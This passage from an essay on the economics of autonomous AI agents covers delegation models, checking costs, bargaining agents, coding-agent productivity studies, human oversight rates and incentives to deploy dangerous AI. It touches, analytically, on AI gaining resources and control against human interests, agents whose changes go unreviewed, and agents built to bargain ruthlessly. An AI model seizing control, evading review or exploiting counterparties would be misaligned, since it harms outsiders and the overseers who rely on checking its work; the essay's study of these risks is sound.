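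All this assumes there is always more work to do. Ide and Talamàs find that if computing power outgrows the supply of work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. In *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, slides for a talk at the Bank of Spain, Garicano (2025) argues that autonomy matters most in this situation. If expert AI can work alone, he expects "full dystopia (or utopia?)", in which people contribute nothing. If it can only advise, he expects everyone to work with it and wages to move closer together.

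### Machines that make mistakes

A machine in this model either solves a problem or produces nothing, so it never gives a wrong answer that looks right and never does damage. It has no goals that could differ from its owner's, and everyone can see exactly how much knowledge it has, so its agency costs, in Jensen and Meckling's terms, are zero.

Even rare mistakes could change the result. A machine that solves half its cases adds 0.5 units per case when it works alone. Suppose that in one case out of 20 it also makes a filing error that does ten units of damage to a client. The average damage is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units per case, so the office would do just as well leaving the machine idle.

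*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds such mistakes to the hierarchy. In its model, the AI sometimes gives confident wrong answers, which only a person who knows the subject can spot, and checking takes time. When the AI takes over the workers' tasks, firms do best to hire fewer but more knowledgeable workers, who check its output and don't pass every doubtful case to an expert. When the AI only extends what workers can do, firms can hire less knowledgeable people. A firm that lets its AI work alone therefore still needs much of the expertise that the AI seemed to replace.

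If checking is expensive, a firm has to decide how much of an agent's work to check. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a formula. Let c be the cost of checking one action and d the expected damage from an unchecked one. Let β measure how much further damage arises because unchecked errors feed into later actions. The best share of actions to leave unchecked is

a* = (c − d) / (2βd),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. In their examples, a firm should leave 78 per cent of actions unchecked if the damage is about a third of the cost of checking, but only 8 per cent if it is four fifths. If the damage exceeds the cost of checking, it should check everything. They present the formula as a conceptual model, and they have not estimated it from data. It does show why the answer can lie between full autonomy and none. The last few unchecked actions do the most damage, because so many of the actions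 before them were unchecked too.

Some work is too expensive to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) separates two conditions. A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a person's wage, but it can verify the result only when checking costs less than the firm is willing to spend. A task can meet the first condition but not the second. If agents become cheaper while experts' time does not, firms will automate more and more work that they can't afford to verify.

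### The buyer who never compromises

Ide and Talamàs also leave out bargaining. Competition sets every wage and rent in their model, so nobody can gain by being stubborn. The economist Daron Acemoglu considers bargaining in *Two models for agentic AI* (2025), an essay in IPS Journal. He contrasts AI advisers, which give people personalised recommendations, with autonomous AI, which decides for them. He prefers advisers, partly because people learn and find purpose by making decisions, and partly because he expects autonomous AI to automate more jobs. But his most important objection is that an agent acting for a person may behave very differently from the person.

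His example is a company that buys an input from another. To put numbers on it, suppose a factory can make a valve for 60 euros and a pump maker values it at 100. Any price in between benefits both, and they have 40 euros of gains to divide. Two people might settle on 80. But if the pump maker's agent offers 61 and refuses to go higher, a factory with no other buyer is better off accepting. The pump maker then gains 39 euros instead of 20 and the factory gains only 1, so the agent has earned its owner an extra 19 euros without increasing the total gain.

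Acemoglu thinks people rarely bargain like this because it gives them a bad reputation and, more importantly, because most of them have neither the nerve nor the desire. A company could train an AI to bargain this way every time. An AI adviser might recommend the same offer, but a person would decide whether to make it.

If the factory also gets a stubborn agent, which insists on 99 euros, there is no sale and both companies lose their 20 euros. Acemoglu compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose many such companies each choose an agent without knowing the other side's choice, and a share p choose stubborn ones.

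1. A stubborn agent earns 39 euros against a flexible one and nothing against another stubborn one, or 39(1 − p) on average.
2. A flexible agent earns 20 against another flexible one and 1 against a stubborn one, or 20(1 − p) + p on average.
3. The two do equally well when p = 0.95. About 90 per cent of negotiations then fail, and each company earns about 2 euros on average instead of 20.

The result depends heavily on how much the stubborn agents demand. If they leave the other side 10 euros instead of 1, half the companies use them, a quarter of negotiations fail and the average gain is 15 euros. In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) analyse agent design more generally as a strategic game, and also find that choices that make sense for each owner can harm the group.

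The example works only if the seller believes that the agent will never change its offer and has nowhere else to sell. The two companies must also not expect to trade often, because a pump maker that ruins its only supplier loses its supply of valves. And an adviser protects the other side only if its user sometimes rejects the advice. Firms can be stubborn without AI. Supermarkets refuse to haggle, and trade continues because shoppers can go elsewhere.

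### How AI agents bargain in experiments

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly Acemoglu's contrast in *Choose Your Agent*. They had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three, trading chips of different colours. Each player valued the colours differently and didn't know the others' values. In one game an AI adviser recommended moves, in another a coach commented on the player's own ideas, and in the third a delegate could act for the player. The same language model powered all three, and players could always choose to act without it.

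A group's total gains rose significantly only when its members had access to the delegate. The AI's proposals created more joint value than people's did in all three games, but people with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored them. Delegates also raised the gains of unassisted players on the other side by 21.6 per cent, because they proposed better trades. Acemoglu had feared the opposite, but nobody had trained these agents to be uncompromising, and all three players in a group had access to the same kind of help. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when one company has a much tougher agent than its supplier.

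It also found that 44 per cent of players preferred the adviser and only 19 per cent preferred the delegate, even though the delegate did better. This counts against Gwern's prediction about buyers. But players of a short game lose little by keeping control, whereas a firm that does so may lose business.

A much larger contest gives more useful evidence about toughness. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) asked 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between them. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached agreement more often but got less from each agreement, while dominant agents got more. In negotiations over several issues, such as a lease, the warm agents still earned more overall because fewer of their talks collapsed. So even an owner who cares only about money may have good reason to choose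 a friendly agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and none faced an opponent who had no alternative to a deal.

Some evidence supports Acemoglu's prediction that agents will make outcomes less equal. In *Agentic Interactions*, a paper from the Chicago Booth business school, people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people negotiating in person, and depended on who had written the instructions.

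Agents can also close many deals without trouble. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic let copies of its model Claude trade for employees at its San Francisco office for a week. The agents completed 186 sales worth just over 4,000 dollars, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. This is weak evidence about companies, though, because colleagues trading small items have little reason to bargain hard.

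The number of completed deals is a poor measure of an agent's worth. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents' choices with those of ideally rational bargainers, which shows whether an agent creates value, gives it to the other side or destroys it by delaying. The pump maker's accounts would show only its own profit.

### Who would pay for autonomy

In the tax office, the owners of the machines gain the most from autonomy. They earn nothing if the machines may only advise, and 5 or 9 units if the machines can work alone. The office makes no profit in any row of the table, because competition forces it to pay out the gains as wages and rent. It would still adopt autonomous machines that solve half the problems, since an office that kept paying its workers 0.60 would lose business to one that paid 0.50 for the same work.

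Ide and Talamàs prove that this competition maximises output, but only if everyone has full information and nobody's choice harms outsiders except through prices. Even then, higher output can leave some people worse off. When machines that solve half the problems start to work alone, the eight workers lose 0.8 units between them, while the helper and the owners gain 5.8. The winners could compensate the workers and still be better off, but the market doesn't require them to.

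Automation can also reduce total income if it reduces what people spend. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes firms that save on wages by automating but lose some customers because workers have less money. Suppose there are four equal firms, and each one that automates saves 5 euros but reduces total spending by 12. That loss is split equally among the four, so a firm that automates alone loses 3 euros and gains 2 overall. If all four automate, each saves 5 but loses 12, leaving it 7 euros worse off. The argument depends on how much total spending falls, since the owners of the machines spend money too.

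*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) adds that an economy can get stuck after such a change. If most firms have automated, the wages that people spend locally may be too low to repay a single firm for rebuilding its team. An economy where most firms use AI to assist their workers can be equally stable. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* that the market may invest too little in AI that supports workers, partly because firms' and developers' incentives are misaligned.

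None of this proves that advisers are better for society, and Acemoglu himself has helped identify one of their dangers. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who make less effort to learn as AI recommendations improve. Beyond some point, better recommendations make people in the model worse off. If the recommendations become accurate enough, the knowledge that people share can eventually disappear, even though each person still gets excellent advice.

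A rule that allowed AI only to advise would also reduce the tax office's output by 5 units with the weaker machines and 8.1 with the better ones. Leaving aside who gets the money, the rule would be worthwhile only if a machine working alone did more damage per case, on average, than the 0.5 or 0.9 units it produced.

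## What agents have delivered to the firms that use them

Ide and Talamàs left it to others to measure how much autonomy adds to output. The largest attempt so far comes from software development, where programmers have worked with several generations of AI and leave a detailed record of what they do. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. They compared three kinds of AI:

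- Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. It is an AI tool.
- A supervised agent edits files and runs tests while the developer watches and approves its changes.
- An unattended agent takes on a whole task, works alone and comes back with a proposed change, which a person can accept or reject.

Even the unattended agent usually leaves the last step to a person, so the study compares degrees of autonomy and has no example of full autonomy.

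Developers tend to try new software when they are busy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. They used developers from a year earlier because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. They measured how much each person's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption differed from its earlier average.

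Their main measure is the commit, a bundle of related changes that a developer saves together. Commits rose by 36 per cent with autocomplete, supervised agents added 109 per cent of the earlier level, and unattended agents added another 34 per cent. Added up and rounded, these are the study's headline figures of 40, 140 and 180 per cent. The effects shrink as the work gets closer to a finished product:

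| Increase in | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unattended agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge a change) | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 10% | 20% | not estimated |

Releases rise by about 30 per cent in total, but that figure covers only the first two columns. Unattended agents cannot publish a release themselves, so Demirer and colleagues did not estimate their effect on releases. Without unattended agents, commits rise by 145 per cent, still far more than releases. The study does not show whether letting an agent work alone gets more software to users.

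The averages also give occasional programmers as much weight as professionals. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 50 to 55, the average increase is 55 per cent, although their combined output rises by only 12 per cent. Among the most active quarter of developers, who made about 20 commits a week, supervised agents added 62 per cent and unattended agents only 7 per cent. A firm with full-time programmers should probably expect gains closer to these.

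Results also varied by product. Developers who started using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, published 29 per cent more releases. The estimated increase was about 1 per cent for GitHub's supervised agent and zero for OpenAI's Codex. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether Claude Code was better or attracted better programmers. They are academics, but they relied partly on confidential Microsoft data about GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft sells.

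As a check, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a popular non-AI program for packaging software. Its adopters made 23 per cent more commits in the long run. Even if that whole increase arose because busy developers are more likely to try new tools, the same effect would explain only a small part of the 109 per cent increase for supervised agents.

### Why most of the extra code never ships

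Demirer and colleagues treat software production as a chain. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with fresh effort, such as reviewing a change or deciding what to publish. Autocomplete speeds up only the first stage, and two numbers determine how much of the gain reaches the next one:

- θ is the percentage by which a stage's output grows when it receives 1 per cent more from the stage before.
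- σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero it can't do so at all, just as a bicycle maker can't replace missing wheels with extra frames. The higher σ is, the easier the replacement.

If the earlier stage produces A times as much and people's effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage produces G times as much, where

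G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ) and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which make ρ equal to −3. The chain then works like this:

1. Autocomplete raises the number of lines by 228 per cent, so A = 3.28. The formula gives G = 1.54, or 54 per cent more files. The measured increase was 51 per cent.
2. With 1.54 as the new A, the formula gives 1.30, or 30 per cent more commits. The measured increase was 36 per cent.
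3. Three more stages reduce the gain to 9 per cent more releases. The measured increase was 10 per cent.

With these values, even unlimited free code would raise releases by only 9.4 per cent, because people would still do all the other work at their old speed.

The estimate of 0.25 comes from autocomplete in 2022, and Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised. When they used the same values to predict the effect of supervised agents, they underestimated the increase in files, commits and pull requests by roughly two thirds, probably because agents also help with the later stages. The estimate measures how poorly extra code substitutes for human review and judgement, but it doesn't set a permanent limit on what agents can add. If agents learn to review code well, more of the gain will reach users.

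More published software doesn't necessarily mean more software that people want. Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month before the spring of 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly the same, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the additional apps are worse or users don't have time to find them. Their app data also exclude software that firms write for their own use, where an agent might save money.

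Demirer advises managers to make teams smaller and move people to the end of the chain, where they can merge, publish and maintain what the agents write (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity*, MIT Sloan).

### Faster work and messier code

Suproteem Sarkar, who teaches finance and applied AI at the University of Chicago, studied what happened after the code editor Cursor added an agent and then made it the default, a change close to replacing a tool with an agent. Sarkar compared organisations that had used Cursor before the agent came out with organisations that did not use Cursor during the study. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025) reports that the first group's rate of merged pull requests rose by 39 per cent relative to the trend in the second. Merged pull requests did not become smaller on average, and developers did not reverse significantly more of them.

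Schulz is Cursor's president, and the study depends on data about his company's customers. The comparison is also small, with 24 organisations using Cursor and eight others, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). If one of those eight merged half as much as usual, the group's average would fall by about 6 per cent. Firms that chose Cursor early may also have been growing faster than the rest for other reasons.

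Productivity figures from companies that sell AI have often been repeated more widely than the evidence justified. GitHub's own researchers arrived at the claim that developers finish 55 per cent faster with GitHub Copilot by timing 95 developers on one exercise. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) traces how this became the most repeated number in the field, and finds that the studies with the weakest checks show the largest effects in favour of AI. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports a more modest result, that projects using the company's own coding agent merged 19 per cent more pull requests a month than similar projects without it.

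*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, found much less lasting benefit from Cursor. It compared 806 public projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The study used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among adopters. If output rose by 50 per cent among adopters and by 20 per cent in similar projects, the estimated effect of Cursor would be 30 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed alike without Cursor.

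In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months. But warnings from programs that scan code for likely faults rose by 30 per cent, the code became 41 per cent more complex, and both increases persisted. He et al. estimate that the build-up of likely faults and complexity then slowed the projects down.

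The projects that He and colleagues studied were mostly small, with a median of three contributors. The researchers identified adopters by a settings file, which shows that someone prepared the project for Cursor but not how much anyone used it. Cursor's agent became the default only in February 2025, so many projects started with an earlier version, but the results were similar when the researchers analysed early and late adopters separately.

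Newer agents may write better code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) follows 37,623 pull requests from five coding agents and comparable people through 90 days of maintenance. None of the agents caused more maintenance work per line than people did. The differences between suppliers were larger than the difference between agents and people. Compared with changes written by people, developers reversed those from the agent Codex half as often and those from the agent Devin 1.3 times as often.

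Agents write so much code that they can still increase total maintenance work, even if each line is as good as a person's. Honeycomb, a software company, reports that it had 32 incidents in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 18.5 a quarter in 2024, while its pull requests rose to about 2.5 times their earlier number. Incidents per pull request therefore fell by roughly 30 per cent, but staff had 70 per cent more incidents to deal with. This is one firm's experience, and the firm had already built safeguards that kept its failures small.

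Firms may also lose some of the knowledge they need to fix such problems. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who used coding agents did better on a first programming task but understood the code less well. They did no better than others when they had to extend it, though they preferred working with the agent. Novices with an agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less. A firm that measures only the first task would pay for the agent and not discover these weaknesses until someone had to change the program.

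### An agent against a search engine

Perplexity sells a search product, which answers questions, and an agent called Computer, which carries out tasks. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's own data to compare pairs of sessions that began with nearly identical requests, one in each product. Computer worked alone for 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. The paper estimates that a matched task took 36 minutes with Computer and 269 minutes for a person who had only Search, a saving of 87 per cent in time and 94 per cent in cost. Users also expressed dissatisfaction 55 per cent less often per request with Computer.

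This is the most direct comparison of an agent with a tool, and it gives the largest effect. But people who type the same request may want different things. Someone who asks Search to "compare payroll software for a small firm" may want three names to look up, while someone who asks Computer may want a finished report. The 269 minutes are an estimate of how long the finished work would take by hand, and the Search user may never have intended to do that work.

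The time saved is also on individual tasks, like the increase in lines of code in the GitHub study. If the manager who receives the payroll report takes two weeks to choose a supplier, the firm gets its new software hardly any sooner. Yang and colleagues find that users of Computer send more follow-up requests to verify and extend the work, so they spend some of the time they save on checking.

### Why the effect has become hard to measure

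In early 2025, METR, the organisation that estimates how long a task AI can complete, ran an experiment that assigned access to AI at random. This reduces the risk that differences in how busy or enthusiastic people are will distort the result. Experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent longer.

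METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers proposed more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers now finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI and the new ones 4 per cent faster, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

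METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

If developers keep the tasks AI helps with most out of an experiment, the result can greatly understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each and two that take 20 hours each. AI saves 10 per cent of the time on the short tasks and 90 per cent on the long ones. If she submits everything, AI cuts her total from 80 hours to 40. If she leaves out the two long tasks, the researchers see a saving of only 10 per cent.

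METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate. It had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some off for reasons unrelated to AI. Agents also make the speed-up harder to measure, because developers start one, work on something else while it runs, and then can't say how long the first task took. The experiment compares AI with no AI, so even a precise estimate would not show how much more an agent delivers than a tool.

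Observational studies such as the one on GitHub avoid the problem of refusal, but researchers have to guess what adopters would have done otherwise. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants cannot choose. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but they might be less like the ones people actually give to agents.

### How much autonomy buyers grant

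Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that buyers give agents more autonomy gradually, rather than as much as possible from the start. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code approved all its actions in advance in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

The same users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, in 5 per cent of turns at about ten sessions and around 9 per cent later on. A turn runs from the moment Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic attributes the increase to experienced users letting the agent work and stopping it when something looks wrong, whereas newcomers check each action beforehand.

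This may be right, but a program that asks for approval at every step by default will also produce this pattern as people discover the settings. Users who dislike delegating may also quit before their 750th session, leaving more trusting users in the data. And an interruption doesn't show that a user is watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information (32 per cent of cases) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17 per cent).

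Most delegated work is short, with the median turn lasting about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns grew much between October 2025 and January 2026, with the top 0.1 per cent rising from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that one of Anthropic's models can complete half of the tasks that take a person almost five hours. A firm may reasonably want better odds than that before it lets an agent work unsupervised.

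Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Software's share of tasks is smaller, since one programming job may involve hundreds of small actions. A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of actions overall, 87 per cent in the simplest work and 67 per cent in complex work. Only 0.8 per cent of actions, or about 8,000, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

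All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells agents and used its own model, Claude, to do the classifying. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so 73 per cent is an upper limit on the involvement it could observe. But a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

More recent data point to heavier use and, in places, little review. In a later report covering October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic put the average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-made changes that larger public projects accepted in May and early June 2026. For 44 per cent of them, GitHub showed no human reviewer other than the author. The share ranged from about one in eight for Cursor to two in three for Claude Code. These figures do not measure how many changes went unread, because the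 author may have read the code before submitting it.

Cursor now offers a mode in which another program reviews risky actions in the user's place. The reviewer blocks around 4 per cent of the actions it examines, and users are interrupted in only about 7 per cent of conversations. Fewer approval requests may reduce approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "accept" without reading, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many harmful actions the reviewer lets through.

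### Demand has grown faster than reported profit

Until recently, firms used autonomous agents mostly as an experiment. A speaker at the AI Engineer conference (2025) reported that 44 per cent of companies had used a fully autonomous coding agent in the previous three months, but that such agents accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of pull requests.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a working paper from OpenAI, describes a sharp rise in weekly users of Codex in the first half of 2026, though far more people still used ChatGPT. The shift towards agents was smallest among individuals, larger in organisations and largest at OpenAI itself. That order roughly fits Gwern's argument about competition, but it could also mean that organisations have more programming to do.

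Better models also lead existing customers to ask for more. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, describes a study of 500 companies by Cursor and Sarkar. Between July 2025 and March 2026, weekly messages per user rose by 44 per cent. Simple requests rose by 22 per cent and complex ones by 68 per cent. Requests for documentation and code review grew by more than 50 per cent, which fits the idea that writing code faster leaves more to explain and check. Usage is a sign of demand but also a cost, especially when a supplier charges by the token, a small unit of text.

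An AI company's total revenue is a poor measure of demand for agents, because one subscription often covers both agents and tools. Cursor has autocomplete and an agent in the same editor. ChatGPT can browse the web and run code as well as chat, while some people use Codex, a coding agent, only for conversation. To show how much revenue comes from agents, a supplier would have to report what customers pay for delegated work separately from what they pay for answers.

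METR offered developers 50 dollars an hour to work on their own projects, on the condition that they do about half of the work without AI. Some refused, which gives a rough idea of what AI is worth to them. A developer who would have worked 20 hours a week under those terms gave up 1,000 dollars a week, far more than a typical subscription costs. Some who refused, though, may simply have disliked working without AI.

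The effect on firms' profits is less clear. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consultancy McKinsey reported that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. That share could stay flat while profit gains grew, because a firm counts once whether its profit rises by 1 per cent or by 20.

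One explanation is that firms add agents without changing anything else, so work piles up at the next step that needs a human. McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot* gives this explanation for software companies, and finds that the most successful ones redesigned the whole process. McKinsey is paid to help firms do this, but its account agrees with what Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub.

Competition can also keep profits flat even when agents work well, as it did in the tax office. Suppose two firms sell websites for 1,000 euros each, and each site costs 900 euros to build. Both adopt an agent that lowers the cost to 800, and competition brings the price down to 900. Each firm still earns 100 euros per site, so neither would report an effect on profit, and their customers keep the whole saving. A third firm that did not use the agent would still spend 900 euros per site and would earn nothing.

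## Why people pay for agents they believe to be dangerous

Competition can push a firm to adopt an agent that lowers its costs. People may build or buy such an agent even if they believe it threatens everyone, including themselves, though it seems natural to expect that belief to stop them.

Some of the people who build AI agents believe AI may be dangerous, but they have not stopped building it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent. He also said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control. Elon Musk, whose company also develops AI, has put the risk as high as 20 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that such figures can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

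Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that a person may choose to use a dangerous system because most of the harm falls on other people. That person may also expect someone else to cause the harm anyway.

### Most of the harm falls on other people

Grace imagines someone who can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or use an AI lawyer for $100. The client believes that the AI is an agent with bad motives, and that humanity is slowly losing power as resources move to such systems. The client cares about this, but one purchase adds very little to the problem, and she would not give up thousands of dollars to prevent that small addition.

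This is an externality, a cost that falls on people who did not make the choice. Suppose the purchase does $50,000 of harm, spread over eight billion people, so the client's own share is far less than a cent. Even if she would pay 10 cents to spare a stranger a dollar of harm, she counts the damage as $5,000, less than the $9,900 she saves. So she uses the AI lawyer, although it costs the world about five times what it saves her.

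A firm can make the same calculation. Let G be its gain from deploying an agent, p the probability of a disaster, H the size of the harm, and s the share of that harm which the firm bears or cares about. It deploys the agent when

G > s × p × H.

Suppose a firm would gain $10 million by deploying an agent that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 billion in harm. The expected harm is $50 million, five times the gain, so a firm that bore all of it would not deploy the agent. A firm that bore less than 20 per cent of it would. At 10 per cent, for example, the firm would expect to come out $5 million ahead, while society as a whole, including the firm, would expect to lose $40 million.

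No company can lose more than it owns, which limits its share of a very large harm. If a firm is worth $500 million, a $5 billion disaster would bankrupt it, but its owners would lose only a tenth of what the disaster cost. Even if a court held the firm responsible for everything, the victims could not collect the rest. Insurance normally fills such gaps, and insurers demand precautions in return. But Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

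Extinction would also kill the people who took the risk, so they bear some of the harm, but only a tiny part of the total. Suppose an engineer would accept a one in 10,000 risk of death for $1,000. If her project raises the risk of extinction by one in 10,000, a $2,000 bonus is more than enough to make up for the danger to herself. If all 8 billion people alive value their own lives as she does, the project costs the world $8 trillion. An engineer who also thinks of her family will want a bigger bonus, but not billions of times bigger.

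Grace's argument applies only to agents that are useful to the people who deploy them. If the AI lawyer lost its client's case or sold her secrets, the client would suffer and switch to another lawyer. The argument fits agents that serve their buyers well at first but harm other people or cause harm later. Grace's example is an AI that mines coal aggressively. It makes money for the mining company, but if it gains enough resources and control, it may mine coal on a scale that harms everyone, including the company.

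### When a rival would cause the harm anyway

The calculation changes again if the harm may happen without the firm. Let q be the probability that someone else would cause it. By holding back, the firm then prevents only (1 − q)pH of expected harm, so it deploys when

G > s(1 − q)pH.

Suppose a developer cares about all the harm (s = 1) but is 90 per cent sure that a rival would cause it anyway. By not deploying, the developer can expect to prevent only $5 million of the $50 million in harm. This is less than the $10 million gain, so the developer deploys. If every developer reasons this way, they all deploy, though none would have done so without rivals.

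This reasoning holds only if the rival would cause the same harm. That may be so if customers whom one developer turns away buy an equally dangerous agent from another. But if each developer's agent carries an independent 1 per cent risk of the disaster, the chance of a disaster is 1.99 per cent with two agents in use and 1 per cent with one. By holding back, the developer prevents $49.5 million of expected harm even if the rival is certain to go ahead. "Someone else would do it" is therefore a poor excuse when each new agent adds to the danger, though anyone who wants to launch has a motive to believe it.

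The value of an agreement between developers depends on how much of the harm they count. Suppose two developers would each gain $10 million by launching, and the expected harm is $50 million whether one or both launch. The table shows one developer's result in millions of dollars, after subtracting the harm it counts.

| | Both hold back | Only this developer launches | Only the rival launches | Both launch |
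|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that counts all the harm | 0 | −40 | −50 | −40 |
| Developer that counts 10% of the harm | 0 | 5 | −5 | 5 |

If two developers count all the harm from launching, they do best when both hold back. Each launches only if it expects the other to, so a reliable way to check on each other could be enough to stop them. If they count only a tenth of the harm, each launches whatever the other does. Both are also better off when both launch than when neither does, so they have no reason to sign or keep an agreement to hold back.

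### Harm that comes late, or from an unknown model

Grace assumed that in many scenarios the disaster would come decades or more after the decisions that led to it. People usually give less weight to distant harm. If they discount the future at a rate r per year, expected harm t years away counts as pH/(1 + r)^t now. At 5 per cent a year, $50 million of harm in 30 years counts as $11.6 million, barely more than the firm's gain. If the harm is 33 years away, it counts for less than the gain, and even a developer who cares about everyone will launch. At 1 per cent a year, the harm in 30 years would still count as $37 million.

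Discounting makes sense when money can repair the damage. A firm that invests $11.6 million at 5 per cent will have $50 million in 30 years to compensate the victims. Nobody can compensate the victims of extinction, and many philosophers deny that a death matters less because it happens later. But Grace is describing how people behave, and as evidence she observes that they rarely give much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it.

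The delay before harm occurs explains less about why developers build agents they consider dangerous than it did in 2022, because some no longer expect that delay to last decades. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. At an annual discount rate of 5 per cent, $50 million of harm in ten years is equivalent to about $31 million today, three times the firm's gain. Someone who shares his view and keeps building must have a reason other than delay.

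One possible reason is that people believe their own work makes a disaster less likely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. Suppose a rival's agent carries a 2 per cent risk and a more careful company's agent 1 per cent. If the careful company takes the rival's place, it cuts the expected harm from $100 million to $50 million and makes a profit. If it only adds a second agent to the market, the expected harm rises. Amodei admits that a company at the frontier also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic's example pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices,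 which he considers woefully inadequate.

Doubt about which model is dangerous also makes it easier to deploy one. Grace describes someone who must decide whether to deploy the largest model so far. They believe that models become an existential threat at some size, but see only a 1 per cent chance that this model has reached it. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career. If they value it nine times as much, a 1 per cent chance of losing it is as bad to them as losing 9 per cent of their career. If cancelling the project would damage their career more than that, they deploy.

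Doubt about whether a given model is dangerous doesn't reduce the total harm. If exactly one model in a hundred is dangerous and firms launch all hundred, the firms gain $1 billion and cause $5 billion of harm. But each launch looks very likely to be safe, and after 50 harmless launches people may conclude that the warnings were exaggerated.

A perfect test would solve this problem, since firms could launch the 99 safe models and hold back the unsafe one. But firms that ignore most of the harm have little reason to pay for the test. A firm that counts all the harm would launch nothing without the test, so it would pay up to $9.9 million per model. A firm that counts 1 per cent of the harm expects to make $9.5 million per launch without the test, so it would pay at most $0.4 million.

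### Firms that keep close oversight can fall behind

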